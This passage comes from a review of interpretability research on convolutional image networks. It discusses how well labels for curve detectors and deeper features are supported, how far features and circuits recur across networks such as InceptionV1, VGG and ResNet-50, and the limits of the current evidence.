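Researchers need not rely on these images alone. Photographs at every level of activation, rotated images, drawn curves and the network with hand-set weights also support the label for the curve detectors. Gorton likewise sampled photographs at ten levels of activation for each feature, because the strongest examples can mislead. Even if a label is wrong, the weights and the effects of ablation are still facts about the network.

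This defence is less effective for deep features. Nobody can draw a dog's head by adjusting two properties, as they can a curve, although Olah and colleagues suggest using a three-dimensional model to vary the angle. Bozoukov found the visualisations for the middle layers hard to interpret and relied on photographs to make sense of them. Sparse autoencoders don't remove the difficulty, because a learned direction needs a label just as a channel does.

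### How far the account extends

Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors appear in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a version of ResNet-50 as well as in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues also saw some of the same low-level features in networks trained on scenes instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal and said that, for stronger evidence, researchers would have to match features across several layers of different networks and show that the weights between them have the same structure. Finding similar features isn't enough, because a fur detector and a dog detector may respond to many of the same photographs.

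The high-low frequency detectors come closest to this standard, because researchers found similar factors in the weights of several networks. For circuits in later layers, the studies described here give separate examples, not matched comparisons. Cheng and colleagues' decomposition shows that a face channel in VGG-16 depends on channels for eyes, a nose and a jaw, and the connectome shows the network's wheel and road features combining. Neither study compared the arrangement of VGG-16's weights with that of InceptionV1's.

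Training can change how much a network combines simple features into more complex ones. Kowal and colleagues compared ordinary ResNet-50 and VGG-16 networks with versions trained on images with altered textures or trained without class labels. These versions had fewer low-level concepts and combined them less. Kowal and colleagues suggest that these networks rely less on texture and colour, which would leave fewer simple features to combine.

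Circuits for different classes may also differ within a single network. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* found that the circuits for different categories shared anywhere from less than 1% to more than 99% of their parts, so studying one circuit may reveal little about another. The detailed traces cover mainly curves, boundaries, cars and dogs, in a 2014 network that learned to tell apart more than a hundred kinds of dog. For newer convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt, the evidence here is limited to Shu's inversions and ablations, which show what channels contain and which ones matter, but not how one layer's features combine to form the next layer's.
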